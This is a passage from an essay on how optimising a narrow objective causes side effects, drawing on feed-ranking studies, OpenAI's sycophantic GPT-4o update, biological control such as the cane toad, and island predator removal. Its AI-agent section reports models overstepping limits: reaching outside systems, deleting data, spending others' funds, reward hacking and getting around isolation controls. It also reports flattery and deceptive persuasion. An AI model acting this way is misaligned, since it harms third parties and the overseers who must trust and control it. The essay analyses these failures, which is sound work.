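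Cross and colleagues also considered a test in which developers compare a system's judgments with people's and accept the system only if large disagreements are rare. In a world that varies continuously, however strict the test is, some set of values will pass it and still rate the worst possible state as the best. For instance, in a toy railway junction with four switch settings, a system can agree with people exactly on three and give its highest rating to the fourth, in which two trains crash.

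These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the objective they construct for a continuous world isn't very natural.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedy is to keep revising the proxy as the world changes. They define the sensitivity of an attribute i as

(∂U/∂s(i)) ÷ (∂C/∂s(i)),

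which is roughly how much utility people gain per unit of resources spent on it. They show that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, then raising the proxy also raises utility, at least for a while.

In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute with value x is 1/(2x). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop. Beyond that point diversity and well-being are more sensitive, and a proxy made of those two would bring the feed back toward it.

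The guarantee has two further requirements. First, the optimizer must not waste resources, so it may lower diversity only if doing so raises revenue. Without this assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the optimizer off immediately, since in the worst case it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Second, the optimizer must change the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time.

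They consider a second remedy, forbidding the optimizer from changing anything outside the proxy. This prevents the harm but can also prevent the benefit. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the feed has no spare resources, so the optimizer can't improve on the starting point.

Combining the two remedies works better. At each step the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the other attributes stay fixed. The designers could first let the optimizer trade diversity for revenue, which moves the feed to (5, 1, 5, 7) with utility 18, and then let it trade well-being for quality, which moves the feed to the best state, with utility 20.

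Neth thinks the remedy assumes the problem is already solved. To choose the right attributes, people must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters, and anyone who can do that hardly needs a proxy. Keeping unmeasured attributes constant is difficult for the same reason.

Neth's more modest proposal is to optimize the best proxy available, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better one. This only requires people to know whether utility is going up or down. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may come late or have some other cause. Institutions may also have reasons to carry on regardless. In China, inflated harvest reports hid the direction of change from the people who could have stopped the campaign.

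### What engagement ranking does to a feed

Social media is a good place to look for these effects, because platforms optimize heavily for engagement and researchers can compare the result with a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Twitter in February 2023. Around that time, Twitter's ranking algorithm relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

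The researchers recruited 806 American users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The comparison therefore holds constant whom people followed. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

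The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations).

The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. The algorithm's political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, but its tweets overall scored 0.06 higher. So the algorithm served users slightly better overall, while showing them political tweets that were angrier and less wanted. This is much milder than the end state in Theorem 1, where everything outside the objective falls to its minimum.

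Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but hostility fell almost entirely because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is also a proxy, and it leaves out exposure to views they dislike. Because the re-ranking used only about twenty tweets per person, it can't show how such a ranking would work on a whole platform.

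The study covers a single moment, so it can't capture how people change what they post once they learn what the algorithm rewards. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about the algorithm in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024, after Twitter had become X, and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition or security, each post expressed. They then compared those values with the ones each user reported holding.

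Posts from the accounts users followed matched the users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own, so on average it favoured posts that fitted their values less well. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

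The likely cause is the weight that the engagement measure gives to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that didn't, presumably to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, yet X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If the algorithm treats these replies as a strong sign of interest, it will show people more posts that conflict with their values. The engagement data came from only 149 people, though, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test of this explanation.

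### Does it change people?

Neither study shows that ranking by engagement has lasting effects on users. To find out whether it does, researchers need to randomly assign people to different feeds and follow them over time.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

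Switching on the algorithm raised engagement, its purpose, by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41% of those who switched to the algorithm had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Some people will welcome such a shift and others won't, but an engagement score doesn't measure it. These estimates come from about 1,200 people who had previously opted out of the algorithm and may not be typical.

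The algorithm had no detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between supporters of the two parties, or life satisfaction. The life satisfaction result counts against a literal reading of the feed example, in which well-being falls to zero. Seven weeks may be too short to see an effect, and one person's life satisfaction isn't the same as a community's well-being. But if engagement ranking made most users miserable, an experiment of this size would probably have shown some sign of it.

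Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had found the same thing, and many people took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't matter politically. Gauthier and colleagues instead suggest that switching the algorithm off had little effect because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. If they are right, stopping an optimizer doesn't necessarily undo its effects, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on stopping it in time.

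Some evidence also suggests that the trade-offs are weaker than the theorems require. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts further down Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much people liked and shared. They also report that platforms have improved user retention by adding survey answers to their rankings. In the model's terms, these feeds had spare resources, so their designers could improve something they had left out with little or no loss of engagement. Theorem 1 describes what happens when optimization is complete, and these platforms apparently hadn't reached that point.

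### OpenAI's agreeable chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published on April 29, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the behaviour on the update's excessive focus on short-term feedback.

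OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause in more detail. OpenAI scores its models' answers on several reward signals during training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial individually, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

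So the training objective probably included honesty but gave too much weight to something else. This is closer to the failure Cross and colleagues describe than to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

When OpenAI decided to release the model, none of its evaluations had measured sycophancy, although it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The evaluations it did run looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

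OpenAI therefore had to choose between good trial results and a vague unease. It relied on the results, and later called this the wrong decision. Users in the trial were rating the same thing the update had trained the model to produce, so their approval was poor evidence that the training had worked as intended.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative or user trials look good.

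This is close to the modest strategy that Neth recommends, and it worked because the harm was visible within days and the old model was still available. A slower change might have been much harder to spot. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. The company gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people took bad advice from it.

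### Models that compete for an audience

Researchers can use simulations to measure what an objective leaves out during optimization. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, running for election and posting on social media. The models got better at all three tasks, but in each case their output also became more dishonest or harmful.

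| Setting | Gain in the objective | What else increased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

On social media, the models produced about 25% more disinformation for every 1% gained in engagement, compared with about 2% more deception for every 1% gained in sales. These are relative increases, so the near-tripling of disinformation matters much less if there was very little to begin with.

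The models behaved this way even when El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful and stick to the facts. The instruction wasn't enough to counteract optimization that rewarded only success with the audience, so a developer may not be able to fix an incomplete objective by adding the missing part to the model's instructions.

Competition makes this harder to fix. A company that notices its model has started to mislead customers can retrain it, but may lose sales to competitors that don't retrain theirs. The exact figures probably won't carry over to real markets, where customers can return a product, complain about it or stop trusting the seller.

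## Control agents that attack more than the pest

Pursuing a sensible objective can still backfire if the method affects much more than the target. Sugar cane growers in Queensland wanted fewer beetles eating their crop, so in 1935 a government bureau released cane toads to eat the beetles. The toads ate many other animals as well, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them.

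Ecologists call harm to species other than the pest a non-target effect. The expected harm depends largely on the control agent's host range, the set of species it can feed or breed on.

A control agent that removed only its target would prevent the harm in this pattern, but not the harm from an omitted function. If every cane beetle had vanished from Queensland's fields in 1935, the growers would have had more sugar and the native predators would have been unharmed. If every sparrow in China had vanished in 1958, insects would still have eaten the crops, because the planners had misjudged the sparrow's role.

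A narrow host range also makes a control agent stop by itself. Suppose that y predators feed on a pest of abundance x, which adds cx to their growth rate, and die at a rate m. A specialist's numbers then change by

dy/dt = y × (cx − m),

so they fall once the pest drops below m/c. This is roughly what happened to the vedalia beetle in California. A generalist also gains ez from other prey, z:

dy/dt = y × (cx + ez − m).

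If the predators' birth rate from eating other prey (ez) is greater than their death rate (m), they keep increasing even after the pest is gone. Rare native species are especially at risk, because the predators can live on common prey while they eat the last of the rare ones.

### The cane toad

White grubs began destroying serious amounts of Queensland's sugar cane in the 1880s. The grubs, the larvae of up to 13 species of native beetle, kill the cane by eating its roots. Under pressure from growers, the state set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900. By 1935 its entomologists had worked on the beetles for about 25 years, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. They had tried insecticides, soil fumigation, fungi and native insects, but the promising methods were too expensive or hard to get.

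Australia had just brought its invasive prickly pear cactus under control with an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, introduced in 1926. According to The Conversation, this success added to the consensus that biological control would solve the sugar industry's problem too. The National Museum of Australia presents the link only as speculation by the historian Peter Griggs. The moth was a poor precedent for the toad, because its caterpillars eat cacti while the toad eats nearly anything it can swallow.

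The evidence for the toad itself was thin. At a sugar industry congress in Puerto Rico in 1932, Raquel Dexter presented a paper on using the toads against beetles in the island's cane fields. According to the Queensland Historical Atlas, Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist from Hawaii who chaired the session, was so impressed that he took two cases of toads back to Honolulu. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also attended and reported the toad's apparent success. Queensland later cited good results in both Puerto Rico and Hawaii, but Hawaii had at most three years' experience with the toads and had started using them because of Dexter's paper. The beetles there and in Puerto Rico were also different species from Queensland's.

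On the night of June 1, 1935, the bureau's Reginald Mungomery and two Hawaiian colleagues caught 102 toads on suburban lawns in Honolulu. All but one survived the three-week voyage. The bureau had built them a pen with a pond and a fountain at an experimental farm near Gordonvale, and they laid eggs there within about a week. On August 19, Mungomery and a junior colleague released 2,400 toads around Gordonvale.

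The toads were released less than two months after they arrived. Griggs found no evidence that the bureau had tested whether the toads even ate the local beetles, although it had spent decades carefully testing other methods. Nobody assessed what else the toads might harm.

The project had the support of Australia's main scientific body, the sugar industry and the Queensland government, and it met the quarantine rules of the time. Releasing control agents without testing them was common practice, so incompetence is a poor explanation for what happened.

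### Froggatt's warning

In September 1935, Pemberton met Walter Froggatt in Sydney and spoke well of the release. Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was sceptical. In *The Australian Naturalist*, he pointed out that the toad had no enemies, ate everything and bred all year round, and warned that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Other scientists called his views "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias".

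After Froggatt lobbied the federal government, the Director-General of Health banned further releases in December 1935. The bureau and the growers then took their case to Queensland's agriculture minister and premier, who pressed Prime Minister Joseph Lyons to overrule the ban. Newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney also supported the releases. Lyons agreed in September 1936, and that month the bureau released thousands of young toads on grub-infested farms.

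The ban might have come too late anyway, because toads from the first releases were already living in the wild around Gordonvale, Cairns and Innisfail, and 101 toads in a pen had produced more than 2,000 in two months. But nobody tried to find out whether removing them was still possible.

### What the toads did

Toads hunt on the ground, while the grubs live in the soil and the adult beetles fly. The bureau's scientists had observed enough of the beetles' habits to see the problem, according to The Conversation, but nobody acted on it.

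For 85 years nobody measured whether the toads had helped the growers. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) then found, in *A famous failure*, no significant increase in sugar production after the release. They suggest that toads may have cancelled out any benefit by eating ants and poisoning lizards that prey on the beetles, and by making crop-eating rodents more common. Sugar output depends on much besides beetles, so the finding doesn't rule out a small benefit, but growers today control the beetles with chemicals.

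The harm to native predators is much clearer. Native Australian frogs don't make the cane toad's poison, so many of the animals that eat frogs had no tolerance for it. The best measurements are of yellow-spotted monitors, lizards up to two metres long that live across the tropical north. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) cites studies showing that monitor populations fall by more than 90% after toads arrive.

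To find out whether the lizards recover, Pettit and colleagues surveyed 24 northern sites in 2019, some with no toads yet and some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. They made 15 one-hour searches of each site over five days and set up eight baited cameras. They found no sign of recovery at most of the sites with toads, even long-occupied ones.

Comparing different places gives weaker evidence than following one place over time, since the places may differ in other ways. However, experimental evidence also suggests that toads cause the decline. When researchers trained monitors not to eat toads, the collapse was less severe.

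The damage varied by region. Lace monitors, which are even larger, live along the east coast, and their numbers at 21 sites barely changed when toads arrived. Pettit and colleagues think this may be because the monitors there have more to eat. Small mammals had already collapsed across the tropics but not in the east, so the toads may have done lasting harm mainly where other changes had left predators short of food.

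Froggatt was right that the cane toad would become a pest, but he worried about what it would eat, and the worst harm was to predators that tried to eat it. A feeding trial would have shown that the toad was a generalist, which should have been enough to stop the project, but not that its poison would kill lizards. Host range is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't cover every way a control agent can affect other species.

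Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres in Australia and are moving west at an estimated 40 to 60 km a year. In 2010 the Australian government thought it unlikely that they could ever be controlled across the country. The toads didn't help the sugar growers and may have slightly reduced their sugar production. They also left Australians in general worse off, and in surveys Australians consistently rank them as their most hated invasive animal, ahead of foxes and rabbits.

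### The wolfsnail, the weevil and the moth

Three other control agents show how harm depends on host range, and on which species live within reach.

People introduced the rosy wolfsnail to Hawaii to attack the giant African snail, another import. But the wolfsnail eats many kinds of snail, and it badly harmed tree snails in Hawaii and French Polynesia that lived nowhere else. Messing and Wright (2006), in *Biological control of invasive species*, count this among the most serious and best-documented cases of harm to non-target species.

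The flowerhead weevil (*Rhinocyllus conicus*) has a much narrower diet, since it feeds on thistles. Canada's agriculture ministry released this European insect in the late 1960s, and the US Department of Agriculture followed, mainly to control the invasive musk thistle. The weevil also attacked more than 20% of North America's native *Cirsium* thistles, including several rare species. The ecologist Svata Louda first noticed it on native thistles in Nebraska in 1993, and within two years its numbers there had multiplied. It could survive without the musk thistle because the native thistles fed it just as well.

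This case differs from the toad's because people already knew that the weevil ate native thistles, as *Good Bugs Gone Bad* (Stewart, 2005) reports. They released it anyway, perhaps because few people cared about thistles. A host-range test can't prevent harm that the people reading the results don't count as harm. Releasing the weevil was arguably a mistake even for people who only wanted fewer weeds. Louda found that insects living on one native thistle also eat bull thistle, an aggressive invader in many western states, and keep it from spreading in Nebraska.

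*Cactoblastis* is the clearest example of how much location matters. The moth eats several kinds of prickly pear. It succeeded in Australia and could do little harm there because the country has no native cacti. In the 1950s people began using it against invasive cacti in the Caribbean. It turned up in Florida in 1989, probably in a shipment of houseplants, and fed on all five of the state's native prickly pears. By 2005 it had reached Alabama, and entomologists feared it would spread round the Gulf to Texas, which has nearly 100 native species of cactus. It also threatens the rare semaphore cactus. Moths that breed in large numbers on common cacti could then overwhelm the rare ones, as in the equation for generalists above.

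The moth had the same host range in all these places, so the people who chose it for Australia weren't wrong. It became a danger when people released it within reach of a continent with many cacti.

### What predicts harm

Messing and Wright conclude from past projects that generalists did more harm than specialists, and that vertebrates did more harm than insects and their relatives. The risk is also greatest when native species are closely related to the pest, as the species the weevil attacked were.

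The difference between vertebrate and insect control agents is partly due to when they were released. Most releases of vertebrates and snails happened before governments regulated biological control. For example, farmers imported the mongoose to Hawaii in 1883 to kill rats in cane fields, and it became a serious predator of native birds. The mongoose was released without oversight, while modern parasitic wasps go through quarantine and host-range testing, so comparing the two animals also means comparing different levels of regulation. Some of the difference may also arise because people are more likely to notice a loss of birds than a loss of moths.

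Control insects with broad diets have done a lot of damage. From 1906 to 1986, the US and Canadian governments repeatedly released a European fly, *Compsilura concinnata*, against the gypsy moth. The fly has four generations between May and October, but gypsy moth caterpillars are around only in May and June. The later generations had to find other hosts, and have used about 200 species of moth and butterfly. When George Boettner's team put 500 caterpillars of the native cecropia moth out on trees, none survived to pupate. Checking the fly's life cycle before releasing it would have shown that it would need other hosts.

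In 1999 and 2000, ecologists collected more than 2,000 native caterpillars from a remote swamp on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. One in five contained imported wasps, mostly from three species that sugar planters had released over half a century earlier. A control agent's host range therefore looks like a better guide to the risk it poses to other species than whether it is a vertebrate.

The effect of these attacks on native populations is harder to establish. Of 243 control agents in Hawaii, 22% attacked something other than their target, but a wasp that kills a few native caterpillars may have no effect on the number of moths. Few studies have followed native populations for long enough to tell. Messing and Wright complain that people on both sides of the argument held stronger views than their data supported.

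Before 1950, people often looked for control agents that could eat many kinds of prey. This probably made some sense to them, since such a predator is less likely to starve after its release. Companies have a similar reason to want general-purpose AI agents, which can keep working when the obvious way to do a task fails.

### AI agents that go outside their task

The closest thing to host range in AI is the range of actions an AI agent can take, which depends on the tools, accounts and networks it can reach and how skilled it is at using them. A general-purpose agent has most of this range however narrow its task is. An agent asked for a statistic may also be able to write software, spend money and break into computers.

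In 2026, both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI disclosed cases of their agents reaching systems outside their tasks. Anthropic reported four incidents, all in tests of hacking skill where the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

One incident affected PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, along with 15 outside systems and a security vendor's database. In another, user data was copied and records were deleted at a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. The other two affected third parties' accounts or systems.

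Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it decided that the models had also behaved badly. It found that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide anything. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

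OpenAI's largest case also began with hacking tests. In July 2026 its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company concluded that one main cause was reward hacking, or completing a task in an unintended way to get a better score, and that another was that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

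This resembles the difference between a specialist and a generalist. A vedalia beetle starves when it runs out of scale insects, but an agent with an impossible task can try something else, and the more it can do, the further it can get from what anyone intended. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents didn't improve their scores.

In hacking tests, the developer has asked for an attack and switched off some safeguards, so the cases that began with routine research tasks are more worrying. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that one model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and another spent someone else's cryptocurrency to finish a task. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by then, and had often discovered them only months after they happened.

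In June an agent researching public health costs in Australia reached non-public files on the government's Medicare statistics portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government had found any sign that the agent saw patients' records. The prime minister said the agent had also written files to a server, which investigators were still checking in September.

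At least one set of cases happened outside testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

These incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no others as severe as its four incidents. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the search relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts and an earlier, smaller search had missed a case. Four in 481 million is far below the 22% of Hawaiian control agents that attacked other species, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts individual runs and the second counts whole species.

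### Would narrower permissions help?

A biologist can choose a control agent with a narrower diet. Similarly, developers can give an AI agent access only to what its task requires. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

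But the limits have to hold. OpenAI had meant to isolate the models in the Hugging Face incident too, but the models got around the controls. *Cactoblastis* probably crossed the sea from the Caribbean to Florida by accident in a potted plant, whereas a capable AI agent can look for a way around its limits.

Anthropic also re-ran its models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence, to test whether better information would have changed what they did. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't authorized. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the PyPI incident, hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent what is off limits therefore seems to help with some models, but it isn't a substitute for restricting them.

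A third option is to check each action before it takes effect. Anthropic found that the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Its separate filters for hacking would have stopped all three.

All of this evidence comes from developers looking back at their own failures. A better test would give the same agent the same tasks, once with broad permissions and once with narrow ones, and count both the side effects and the tasks it finished. Finished tasks matter because people use general-purpose agents for their breadth. Blocking an agent from sending email, for example, prevents it from sending the wrong email but also keeps it from doing much of an assistant's job.

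The comparison with host range is loose in other ways. Evolution sets what a beetle can eat, whereas a developer can change an AI agent's permissions in minutes and its training in weeks. A developer can also stop an agent, while a released insect breeds. As the entomologist May Berenbaum told Stewart, "You can't round it up." But stopping an agent doesn't restore records it has deleted or recover data it has made public.

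The harm also arises differently. The toads killed lizards by being poisonous, not by trying to control beetles, while the AI agents reached other systems because those systems seemed useful for the task. The species most at risk from a control agent are often the pest's relatives, which biologists can list and test in advance. It is much harder to list the systems most at risk from an AI agent, because they include any system that holds something that would help it finish its task.

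## Indirect effects: removing one species changes others

Some control methods, unlike the cane toad, kill only their target, but even these can do harm. Every species eats, is eaten by or competes with others, so removing it also changes their numbers.

An indirect effect is one species' effect on another through a third, as when China's sparrows protected grain by eating insects. In a trophic cascade, a change in a predator's numbers affects the animals it eats and then the plants they eat. In mesopredator release, people remove a large predator, and a smaller predator it used to kill becomes more common. The smaller predator may then do more damage than the large one did.

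Removing a predator often helps its prey directly and hurts it indirectly, so predicting the net effect requires knowing how strong the links in the food web are, as well as which links exist. China's planners, by contrast, could have avoided their mistake by finding out what sparrows ate.

### Why the net effect can have either sign

Suppose an island has cats, rats and petrels, which are seabirds that nest in burrows. Cats eat rats and petrels, and rats eat petrel eggs and chicks. Removing one unit of cats spares 0.2 units of petrels directly, but it also adds 0.5 units of rats. If each unit of rats costs b units of petrels, the net change in petrels is

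0.2 − 0.5b.

The net effect on the petrels is zero when b = 0.4. They gain 0.05 if b is 0.3 and lose 0.05 if b is 0.5, so a team that had measured b as 0.4 to within 25% couldn't tell whether removing the cats would help.

The 0.5 depends on the rats' own biology. Let ΔC, ΔR and ΔP be the changes in cats, rats and petrels once the island has settled down again. At the new balance, the pressures on each population must cancel out:

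rats: 0 = −e ΔC − r ΔR

petrels: 0 = −a ΔC − b ΔR − ΔP.

Here e is how strongly cats hold back rats, a is how strongly cats hold back petrels, and r is how strongly crowding makes rats hold back each other. (The units are chosen so that the same crowding effect for petrels is 1.) Removing one unit of cats means ΔC = −1, which gives ΔR = e/r and

ΔP = a − b × e/r.

The example above has a = 0.2 and e/r = 0.5. If food is so scarce that extra rats soon starve, r is large and removing the cats adds few rats. So the effect of cats on petrels depends partly on how much food the rats have.

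Rats also breed better when they eat more petrels. Adding a term f ΔP to the rats' equation to account for this divides the change in petrels by 1 + bf/r. The change becomes smaller but keeps its sign, so the tipping point stays at b = 0.4.

Ecologists do the same calculation for larger food webs with a community matrix A, as Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, explain. The entry A(i, j) is the change in species i's growth rate when species j becomes slightly more common. A press perturbation is a sustained push on one or more species, such as trapping that continues year after year. If h lists the pushes on each species' growth rate, the populations settle where AΔ + h = 0, so

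Δ = −A⁻¹h.

Each entry of −A⁻¹ is the net effect of one species on another, added up over every route through the food web. The number of possible indirect routes grows geometrically with the number of species, and the effect along each route is a product of several uncertain link strengths. Since ecologist Peter Yodzis's 1988 work, several studies have found that moderate errors in the link strengths can reverse the predicted direction of a species' response.

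Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, found that even in food webs with only about 25 pairwise interactions, predicting how species would respond to a disturbance required very accurate estimates of the interactions' strengths. Rough estimates still gave better predictions on average than knowing only who eats whom.

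Iles and Novak later got more encouraging results from 5,000 simulated food webs, each starting with 10 to 60 species. They set the strength of each interaction from the species' body sizes instead of drawing it at random. They then introduced errors of up to a factor of ten and counted how often the predicted direction of change was still right. Larger webs were harder to predict, as before, but more densely connected ones were easier. Body size produces a few strong interactions and many weak ones, so most disturbances fade before they travel far. *Spatial complexity enhances predictability in food webs* reports that models with many connected habitats were also more predictable.

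All of this assumes a small disturbance to a community close to a stable balance. Killing every cat on an island is a large disturbance, so the formula is more useful for explaining why surprises happen than for predicting what a particular eradication will do.

### Little Barrier Island

Little Barrier Island (Hauturu) is a forested reserve of about 3,000 hectares off northern New Zealand. Pacific rats arrived with early Māori settlers, and cats arrived in about 1867. Between 1977 and 1980, trappers killed every cat on the island, mostly with leg-hold traps and poisoned bait (Griffiths, Bell and colleagues, 2019, *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication*).

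After the cats were eradicated, Cook's petrel, a pigeon-sized seabird that lays one egg at a time, bred much less successfully. Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland, who led the research, thinks the cats had been keeping rat numbers down. After the government eradicated the rats too, in 2004, the petrels bred better than they had with both predators present, according to the NZ Herald. The black petrel, which also nests on the island, responded differently.

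| | Cats and rats | Rats only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook's petrel, burrows that produced a fledged chick | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| Black petrel, breeding success | 50–60% (1977–78) | 72% (1996) | 85% (2015–16) |

The black petrel gained from both removals. In some years before 1980, cats killed up to two-thirds of its young as they emerged from their burrows, and up to 28% of the adults at the colony. It is much larger than Cook's petrel, so it is probably harder for a small rat to attack. In the example's terms, a was high and b was low. The island had perhaps 50 to 100 breeding pairs before the cat removal, and now has up to 600.

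The effect also varied with altitude. Removing the rats made little difference to Cook's petrels on the lower slopes, though about 90% of the petrels nest higher up. According to Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats*, the researchers thought rats on the lower slopes had more other food, but they called the contrast "puzzling".

The petrel figures have no comparison island and were measured decades apart, so something else could have changed in between. But the sharp rise in the first breeding season after the rats were gone is strong evidence that rats were the main problem. We can't tell from breeding success how removing the cats affected the total number of Cook's petrels. Cats eat adults as well as chicks, and these birds can live for 30 years, so sparing adults may have made up for some of the lost chicks.

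Whether removing the cats backfired depends on which species are considered. Cook's petrels bred less successfully for more than 20 years, and trapping data suggest that skinks declined. Meanwhile, black petrels increased, and two other native birds, the kōkako and the tīeke, spread across the island after conservationists reintroduced them. For the reserve as a whole, removing the cats was probably still better than leaving them.

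Eradicating the rats took 55 tonnes of poisoned bait, which helicopters dropped over the island. Some Māori objected because the rats were culturally important to them. The bait killed birds of several species, including three kiwi, but surveys found no effect on their populations. Afterwards the number of skinks caught in traps rose 18-fold, and in 2013 researchers found the New Zealand storm petrel, once thought extinct, breeding on the island.

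Even this success had surprises. Managers had hoped for more forest birds, but the total number hasn't changed, and several species have declined. Invasive wasps also disappeared from the island, for reasons that were still unknown when Griffiths and colleagues wrote.

Removing a predator can also cause its protected prey to decline in a simpler way, without a second predator. *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom‐bust dynamics following predator removal* (Haller‐Bull and Bode, 2021) describes models in which a native plant-eater multiplies once its predator is gone, eats too much of its food supply, and crashes below its original numbers. This could explain why some Australian marsupials declined after managers controlled foxes. It doesn't fit Little Barrier well, because Cook's petrels feed at sea and recovered as soon as the rats were gone.

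Removing cats from islands usually helps seabirds, although rats have sometimes slowed the recovery, according to *Cat Gets Its Tern*. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* describes a model of how cats and rats together affect nesting tropicbirds on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where a cat eradication began in 2010. The model is meant to help managers avoid repeating the Little Barrier result.

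### Macquarie Island

Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney (2001), in *Viewing Invasive Species Removal in a Whole-Ecosystem Context*, warned that side effects like these become more likely as the number of interacting invaders grows. Australia's subantarctic Macquarie Island had four invasive mammals: cats, rabbits, ship rats and house mice. In the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. The rabbits were stripping the vegetation, and from 1978 rangers controlled them with the myxoma virus, which causes a fatal disease in rabbits.

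By 2001 the rangers had eradicated the cats. Rabbit numbers then rose sharply, and the rabbits ate large parts of the island's plant cover. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) documents the damage with satellite images and vegetation surveys, attributes it to the removal of the cats, and puts the cost of further conservation work at more than A$24 million.

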